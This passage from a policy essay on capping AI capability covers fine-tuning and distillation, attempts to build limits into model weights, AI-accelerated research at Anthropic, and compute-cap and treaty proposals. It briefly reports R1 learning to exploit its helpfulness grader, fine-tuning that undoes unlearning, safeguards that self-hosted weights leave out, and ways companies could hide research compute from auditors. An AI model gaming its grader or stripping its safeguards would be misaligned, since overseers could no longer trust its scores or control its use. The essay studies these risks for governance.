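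Meters inside the chips could eventually give better evidence. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults and are accessible through the chip's own software, so a determined owner could probably interfere with them. Purpose-built meters might take up less than 1% of a chip's area. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop them, and it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. Older chips without meters would still be in use.

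All three limits become much weaker once other people hold the weights. Somebody who has downloaded an open-weight model, or stolen a closed one, can run it on private hardware with no billing system, customer account or usage policy. The largest open models take up around a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett notes that it could be infeasible to prove to other countries that every copy is gone. For such models, only limits on hardware remain, and these are least effective on small clusters.

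Inference limits therefore make the most sense for closed models that run on a few companies' servers. Per-user limits, combined with monitoring of large clusters, could slow mass use of these models and make very large searches easier to notice, but they would not guarantee that a model stays below expert level on any particular problem.

Regulators could also allow for extra inference when they set the original limit. Ord suggests, as one option, pairing a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for ordinary models with a lower one, such as 10^24, for models post-trained for long reasoning. This would cover more of the models that gain from large inference budgets, but he concedes that it would complicate a rule whose main virtue is simplicity. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk.

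Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. It is difficult to decide how large the buffer should be. On AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. A buffer based on those scores would have to cover unmeasured gains from larger token budgets and from scaffolds not yet written.

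## Fine-tuning and distillation: changing a model after release

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which larger token budgets and better scaffolds do not. Anyone with a copy of the model can fine-tune it, so approving a particular model under a cap requires accounting for everything that other people can turn it into. One common form of fine-tuning is distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) on answers written by another (the teacher).

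### What fine-tuning costs

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer takes a pretrained model and a set of questions with good answers, and adjusts the weights to make answers of that kind more probable. Each token takes about six FLOP per weight, the same as in pretraining, but fine-tuning takes much less compute because it needs far fewer tokens. The model has already learned language, facts and much else from trillions of tokens in pretraining.

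A small amount of fine-tuning can substantially raise a released model's score on a mathematics test. In early 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025, *s1*) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which is about seven chip-hours, or $14 at $2 an hour. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 26.7% to 50%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers also made the model keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so the run used at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or one part in 400,000 of the EU's threshold.

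The Chinese company DeepSeek used far more data in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of which were worked solutions from an early version of its R1 reasoning model. The examples average about 5,400 tokens. Training a 32-billion-weight model on them for two or three passes takes roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $3,000 at typical chip speeds and the same hourly price. DeepSeek also trained a model of that size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to see whether it could do as well without a teacher model.

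| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat version | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 examples, plus forced longer reasoning | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| 800,000 examples from DeepSeek | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| *R1 itself, for comparison* | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The student with 800,000 examples came within about 7 points of its teacher, R1, on the AIME. These prices leave out the cost of making R1, which was also modest. DeepSeek puts R1's post-training at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it quoted for training the model R1 was built on.

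By 2026 these scores were out of date, and people who fine-tune open models had much better ones to start from. On 16 July, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose. Few individuals have the hardware to fine-tune a model that large, but many companies do. Ivanov's estimate of the gain from post-training, the best from 2026, is 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index at constant pretraining loss.

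### Drawing out ability and adding it

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by drawing out an ability it already had or by adding a new one. Better testing before release could have found an existing ability, but not one added later.

The s1 fine-tuning seems to have drawn out ability the model already had. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, and a grader judged only 53.6% of the worked answers correct. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples added little. The model apparently learned to reason at length and check its work, using mathematics it had picked up in pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also treats the result as evidence that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained weights.

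DeepSeek's smallest student model also suggests that training on a teacher's examples passes on a way of working without much of the knowledge. With only 1.5 billion weights, it scored 28.9% on the AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. But on GPQA Diamond, which takes a lot of scientific knowledge, it scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9%.

But a model needs some existing ability for fine-tuning to draw out. When DeepSeek tried pure reinforcement learning on two of its own smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion weights, their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve, and their answers just got longer and more repetitive. Yet a 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialised in mathematics scored 22.3% after the same kind of training, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally tuned version. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model gains, and what it learned in pretraining seems to matter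 a lot.

It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning adds ability to a large model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained without worked examples, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME over 10,400 training steps. If the original model could already solve most of those problems once in a few hundred tries, the training drew out ability the model already had by making rare successes common. But a model that reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally can start to solve harder ones occasionally, and after enough rounds of training it may solve some that the original never could.

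### How slow answers train a faster model

Developers can run that process deliberately. Partway through R1's training, DeepSeek had the model write several solutions to each problem in a large set and kept only the correct ones. It then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on those solutions and continued with reinforcement learning. Making the data took 5,000 chip-hours, which cost about $10,000.

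Training a model on its own correct solutions can reduce the inference compute it needs later. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time. In 64 tries, it has a 96% chance of producing at least one correct solution, but a user who wants that reliability has to run 64 tries on every problem. A developer can run them once, train the model on the solutions that pass a check, and end up with a model that solves such problems half the time on its first try. The new model's weights permanently retain some of the benefit of the extra tries, and running it 64 times can then help solve harder problems.

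This undermines two of the limits on inference. High running costs offer no protection if the developer pays them only once, and a cap on tokens per customer task does not apply to data that a company generates for itself. In the breach-time formula, k would rise with each round. Distillation from another company's model saves money in the same way. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

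The loop depends on a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. When DeepSeek used a learned model to grade helpfulness, the grades kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, because R1 had learned to exploit the grader. DeepSeek also failed to get repeated improvement from a structured search through partial solutions. The loop is therefore probably fastest in mathematics and programming, and much slower where only a person can judge the answer.

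Each round of training is also limited to problems the model can solve at least some of the time. The finished R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on a single try and 90.0% within 64 tries. It had no correct solutions to train on for the remaining tenth, so it would have to learn from other problems first.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Copying a file leaves nothing for an inspector to find, and each downloader can copy it again. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If a developer had shared the weights only with a small group, authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. Even if the model never left the company, it is difficult to be sure that every copy has been erased, because ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and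 saves earlier versions.

Some safeguards also run only on the company's service, so people who run the weights themselves can leave them out. DeepSeek's R1 service checks users' messages against a list of risky terms, and a second model reviews the flagged conversations. On HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, R1 scored 89.3 out of 100 with this system and 35.0 without it. The lower score was partly due to R1 writing out copyrighted song lyrics.

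Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it to become so. That seems the right standard for a release that nobody can undo, but it is demanding because testers would have to allow for fine-tuning methods that don't exist yet. Ivanov's figure of 6.9 points a year gives a rough idea of the margin needed. If skilled developers kept improving a released model at that pace, it would have to start about 14 points below the ceiling to stay under it for two years, and about 35 points below to stay under it for five.

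### Can developers build a ceiling into the weights?

This would matter less if a released model could not learn dangerous skills. Developers have tried two main ways to build such a model. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose certain knowledge, while data filtering keeps the relevant material out of pretraining so the model never learns it.

Unlearning has held up poorly against fine-tuning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods, evidently because the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

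Filtering the pretraining data works much better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing text related to biological threats. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards in the comparison withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated ability from the filtering. Because the filtered models contain little of the removed knowledge, an attacker has to add it rather than recover it.

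At six FLOP per weight per token, training on 300 million tokens still takes only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly half the upper estimate for the s1 run. A determined group could use far more compute than that, so much of the protection comes from the work of finding and preparing the specialised text. The filtered models could also use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so a scaffold with a search tool can supply at least part of what the filter removed.

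Filters also make mistakes, and in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues looked for a method that tolerates those mistakes. During training, they steered what a small model learned about biology into a separate part of the network, then deleted that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a standard unlearning method, though that method offers little resistance to fine-tuning.

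General ability is harder to cap by filtering training data, because models learn to reason from mathematics, computer code and ordinary argument, and a filter can't recognise expert-level reasoning as a subject. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra doubts that Microsoft managed to remove even explicit reasoning examples from a recent model's training text, since they are now all over the internet. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that might have overlapped with mathematics tests, and still warns that paraphrased questions may have got through. Filtering could plausibly limit knowledge of a few dangerous subjects, but filtering enough to limit general reasoning would mostly produce a worse model, and a developer could train a smaller one instead.

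### The dispute over Chinese distillation

Customers can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, even if its weights are secret. In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said the companies had got around regional bans through resellers known as "transfer stations" and had shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

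The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

China rejected all of this the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been slightly softer in private talks in Chengdu in July, where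 they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports.

Reuters found Chinese research papers that openly describe distilling American models, including one from 2024 that used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. The disagreement is over how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

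The Zyphra researcher agrees with those two, arguing that distilled examples mostly give a model a starting point and that the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. R1-Zero had already shown that a developer can skip this first step, though with some loss of efficiency. Chinese companies could also pay human experts to write examples, as American companies do, but buying answers from a model is much cheaper. In *How distillation is used today*, natolambert agrees that distillation matters less as the role of reinforcement learning grows, though it can still help a model enter a new field such as research-level physics.

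Some details in the advisory are also hard to believe. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July, and natolambert thinks this left too little time for Fable 5 to have had any effect on K3. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out after that period, and well after the original R1.

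The volumes were not trivial, however. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reproduces Anthropic's figures of over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude for Moonshot and over 13 million for MiniMax. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to bring a 32-billion-weight model close to R1. Exchanges and training examples aren't equivalent, since one programming task can take dozens of exchanges, but data on this scale could plausibly save a company months of work. Interconnects expected DeepSeek's much smaller use to have a negligible effect. The word "core" looks like an exaggeration, at least for DeepSeek, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question for Moonshot and MiniMax.

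US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of distillation that Chinese companies that copy American models "can never get ahead of us". That is roughly true if they only imitate. Under a capability cap, distillation could bring outsiders up to about the level of the best permitted model, but then they would have no stronger model to copy. If reinforcement learning supplies most of the gains, however, they could keep improving on their own. Cutting off their access to the models they copy would delay them in reaching the cap but would not stop them from passing it.

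### What regulators could control

Fine-tuning runs are too small to police directly. No inspector would notice a run of seven chip-hours, and the modification rules in EU and California law apply only at far larger amounts of compute. Regulators can instead control who gets a model's weights and, to some extent, who gets its answers.

Weight security comes first, because someone who steals a closed model's weights can fine-tune it as freely as an open model. Weight security doesn't prevent distillation, so the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, share what they find with each other and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Sharing information makes sense when the requests are spread over many providers. Altering answers is riskier, because a company that suspects the wrong customer would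 be giving a hospital or an engineering firm worse answers without telling them.

Hiding the model's written reasoning may do more to limit distillation. natolambert says that answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on, and that distillers get the reasoning by working around the service's intended behaviour. But hiding the reasoning also keeps outside researchers from reading it, and it is one of the main places to look for misbehaviour.

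A company can also let customers fine-tune a closed model on its own servers. The customer sends the training data and gets access to the result, but the company keeps the weights. It can inspect the data, test the modified model and withdraw it if somebody later finds a problem. Proper tests are expensive, however, and a company with thousands of customers will be tempted to check only a few of the modified models, or to test them with smaller token budgets than it used for the original. Harmless-looking data can also have effects that no inspection would predict.

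The strictest option is to forbid releasing weights above a set level of capability. Companies could then still correct their strongest models and cut off distillers who use them as teachers. The second benefit may be larger than it sounds because, as natolambert notes, the best teacher is often not the strongest model, and open models may be easier to distil from.

The rule would have serious drawbacks. Outside research such as Ivanov's and the s1 experiment depends on open weights. Hospitals and governments that can't send their data to a foreign company would lose the best models they can run themselves. A few companies would control all access to the most capable systems, a form of the concentration of power that Carlsmith worries about. The rule would also need China's agreement to have much effect. If it bound only American and European developers, users would switch to Chinese open-weight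 models such as the next Kimi.

Delaying the release of a model's weights would give up less than banning it. Developers could offer the model only through hosted fine-tuning for its first year, then release the weights if nobody had pushed it near the ceiling. Skilled customers would then have found many of the possible improvements while the company could still withdraw the model. People would invent more improvements after the first year, so the release level would still need a margin for those.

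## AI-assisted research at Anthropic and a proposed cap on research compute

AI systems can also look for better algorithms, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods. A cap at expert level permits systems as good as an expert AI researcher, and a company with enough chips could run a very large number of them. Each improvement they find lowers the compute needed to reach the forbidden level. A cap at expert level may therefore speed up its own erosion, while a cap well below a competent researcher's ability would not. The effect is already measurable at one company, although its models do not yet match top experts in every field.

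### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

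METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have a clear standard of success, about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

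Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Outsiders could easily have missed the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the scores of released models also fit steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation. A regulator who tracks only public models could therefore be using an outdated value of g, the yearly efficiency factor.

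METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI still cannot by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers told METR of "signs of life". So most of the acceleration seems to come from people working with AI.

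Outsiders cannot check the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, which anyone setting a compute limit would want to see, and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot verify this finding.

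### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automated research is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, still below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's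 early warning threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a US securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, expecting the acceleration is enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic still conceded less than METR had estimated five days earlier.

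In a spring review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) raised a related objection, that the report's argument ignored the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research. Regulators could make the same mistake if they plan to revise a compute cap only once AI can replace human researchers. By then, efficiency may already have been growing at twice the assumed rate for a year or more.

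### What faster research does to the margin

By the breach-time formula, a hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years if efficiency grows threefold a year. If research goes twice as fast, efficiency triples every six months and so grows ninefold a year. This doubles ln(g), the formula's denominator, so the margin lasts 2.1 years.

That may be too generous, because capability depends on training compute as well as efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units a year while training compute still contributes one, efficiency has to contribute three. By similar reasoning, Cotra estimates that if better software doubled the rate of overall progress, efficiency must be growing about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. The 4.2-year margin would then last 1.4 to 1.7 years.

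She also works out how much AI must be helping the researchers. They need computers to test their ideas, so speeding up their work tenfold does not make discoveries come ten times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, she takes efficiency to be growing two to three times as fast, which requires a four- to ninefold increase in labour. She raises this to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of around twelvefold.

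METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured a smaller speedup by comparing two models. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This is consistent with the larger estimates, since people without any AI might have been far slower than either group. Although the study was a pilot on a single task, I would trust it more than staff members' guesses about their own productivity.

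### The feedback loop

Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can then find still better algorithms. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Assume also that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed, so that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research done per month. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months:

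- With r = 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months, and progress keeps accelerating.
- With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months.
- With r = 0.5, the next three take 24, 48 and 96 months, and progress fades.

If efficiency growth accelerated, a fixed limit would quickly become obsolete. If the logarithmic rate of growth started at its old level and doubled every year, the hundredfold margin would last 2.0 years, compared with 4.2 at a constant rate. A 10,000-fold margin would last 2.8 years instead of 8.4.

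An effective ceiling would weaken the loop somewhat, because better algorithms could no longer make each AI researcher smarter than an expert. Better algorithms could still make AI researchers faster and cheaper to run, and a cap on each system's skill does not limit how many systems can run.

### Does a shortage of experiments stop the loop?

The simple model leaves out the compute that experiments use. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group examines whether this would stop an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI makes progress faster and faster. It uses a formula that economists apply to factories:

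Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute for research, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and α is the weight on compute, which Forethought sets at 0.5. The parameter ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. At ρ = 1, either can fully replace the other. When ρ is negative, adding more of one helps less and less unless the other also grows. In that case, if K stays at 1, the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's, however large L becomes.

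| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Epoch AI, in an argument quoted by Forethought, says compute is a bottleneck because machine learning is an experimental science, and past a certain point extra researchers add little if they are all waiting for the same chips. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, but a study of US manufacturing implies about −0.4. Epoch AI thinks this value would be enough to end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Estimates from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

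Forethought gives several reasons to think AI research is less constrained than that. The economic studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold increase is a huge extrapolation. Over longer periods, businesses reorganise around whatever is plentiful, and estimates of ρ move closer to zero. AI researchers can also often learn about large experiments by running small, cheap versions of them, which a washing-machine factory can't do with its production line. And when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability.

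A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't provide more of those. Forethought answers that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over ten years. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This answers the extreme version of the objection well, but large experiments could still become the constraint once labour is a thousand times more plentiful.

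The essay's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

One of Forethought's arguments, that AI researchers will keep getting smarter, would be weaker under a capability cap. The median guess among eight AI researchers in a survey was that replacing every median researcher with one as good as the best would speed up progress sixfold. A cap at expert level would allow most of that speedup but nothing beyond it. After that, a company could only add more copies or run them faster, which is closer to what the factory studies measured.

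The acceleration at Anthropic does not settle the dispute. Every value in the table gives a speed between 1.8 and 3.2 with ten times the labour, so a company with a tenfold uplift would see roughly the same acceleration whichever side is right.

Some of the acceleration may come from additional compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to increase their compute in proportion. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, compute supplies 45% of the gain in log terms. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half, not 80%, and that this favours limits on research compute. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because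 experiments are a separate use of compute. His argument is partly inferred from incentives, and public figures on how Anthropic divided its compute over the period would test it better.

### A 15% cap on capabilities research

Larsen and Dean proposed a cap on research compute in November 2026. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and the cap would then move compute away from research that makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

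In one example, a company devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities and 19% to serving customers before the cap. In a second example, the share for capabilities falls to 20%, the share for serving customers rises to 51%, and the shares for safety research and misuse monitors each rise from 4% to 11%.

The company first logs every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and who ran it. For research jobs, the log also records the code, the datasets and any AI agent that started the job or was started by it. The company converts the chip-hours to a common unit across chip types, and then AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capabilities work.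 Larger projects would be more likely to appear in the sample.

The proposed disclosures would first go in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in a document that carries real legal liability, such as a financial report. A chief executive who is legally responsible for the figures would want to be sure they are right.

Anthropic has proposed something similar. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety midway through METR's visit, before METR reached any conclusion. An auditor under this proposal would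 need the power to finish that check.

### What counts as capabilities work

Larsen and Dean count any compute that makes models more capable, even if the same work also makes them safer. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. It also covers customers' conversations if the company later trains on them.

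The 15% limit covers the compute that runs AI research agents as well as the compute for their experiments. This matters because a limit on experiments alone would let a company run a million AI researchers as long as they did not use the training cluster.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, developed a more detailed definition of these activities. They want restricting the listed activities to slow progress substantially, even when companies relabel their work to avoid the restriction, and they want experts to agree on whether most cases count. The simplest definition that meets these standards counts everything an AI company does. They would exempt some activities so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and outsiders can access the models and learn what the models can do.

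Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. Suppose a safety team trains a model to notice errors in its own reasoning. The model may become more honest, but it will probably also get better at programming, so a strict auditor would count the project. Some of the most useful safety research would then have to compete for the same 15%. If the boundaries prove too hard to judge, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

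They also ignore activities that need very little compute. That is reasonable for human researchers working at a whiteboard. The omission would matter more if Forethought is right that abundant AI labour can learn a great deal from very small experiments, though running the AI researchers also takes compute, which would still show up in the logs.

### How companies could evade it

Larsen and Dean list seven attacks on their own scheme and conclude that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. Two of the attacks that worry them most can happen without anyone deliberately lying. A company may do capabilities research on compute outside the audited system, or it may misclassify capabilities work. They propose that companies explicitly state that they do neither. Executives could also lie, or employees could conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

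A company could get outside compute without a secret data centre. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that it could use a competitor's public model for its own research. It could also use a model that appears to be serving customers to do AI research, and somebody could then bring the results back into the company. Both would be recorded as ordinary customer use. Auditors therefore need an inventory of all the relevant compute as well as the company's account of how it uses that compute. To prevent the first method, they also need to examine what the competitor's customers are doing.

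Larsen and Dean think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6%, even against companies that try hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, or 1.4 times the limit. That would weaken the cap without making it useless. The estimate still needs to be tested inside a real company, preferably with a team paid to hide work from the auditors.

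### Slower progress or the same progress elsewhere

Forethought's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a cap would slow a company that obeys it, even one with a huge supply of AI researchers. If a company with ten times its original research labour cut its capabilities compute from 66% to 15% of the total, that would be a reduction by a factor of 4.4. If it cut only experiments, software progress would slow from 3.2 to 1.5 times the original speed at ρ = 0, and from 2.4 to 0.8 times at ρ = −0.4. If it also had to cut AI labour by the same factor, progress would slow by 77% at either value of ρ. The cap would therefore slow progress by roughly half to three quarters. When only experiments are cut, the slowdown is greater if the sceptics are right about bottlenecks.

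A cap on research compute has an advantage over limits on individual training runs because it also slows the discovery of better algorithms. Lifland notes that if regulators only delay training runs, companies keep improving their algorithms and build up an overhang.

The effect fades, though, because a percentage does not limit the absolute amount of compute. If a company's total compute doubled every year, 15% of it would equal today's 66% after about two years. Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If efficiency still tripled every year, then after about 16 months the company could run as many experiments at a given level of ability as it did before the cap. With both effects together, it would take ten months. Slower efficiency growth would lengthen the last two times, but a cap on research compute is a proxy limit and erodes like the others. Regulators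 could slow the erosion by setting the limit in chip-hours and lowering it every year.

Some of the lost progress would also move to other organisations. In the examples, customers get 2.7 times as much compute as before, which makes it cheaper for them to build research systems like PSI's or improve their own models. If only one company adopts the cap, its competitors can carry on and hire its frustrated researchers. Larsen and Dean hope that verified disclosures would let companies trust each other enough to slow down together, which seems plausible for a handful of American companies with similar auditors. Such an arrangement would not address developers in other countries or smaller laboratories that work on published algorithms.

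I think the cap would slow efficiency growth at the companies it covers, and that a delay of about a year is plausible if all the leading companies take part. Larsen and Dean think this delay most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up a more durable system.

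## MIRI's proposed treaty: a compute ceiling backed by limits on research

A treaty could provide the more durable system that Larsen and Dean have in mind, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. The treaty would cap training compute. It would also ban much of the research that produces better algorithms, because the drafters expect such research to make the cap less effective.

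### The compute lines

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any other run above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

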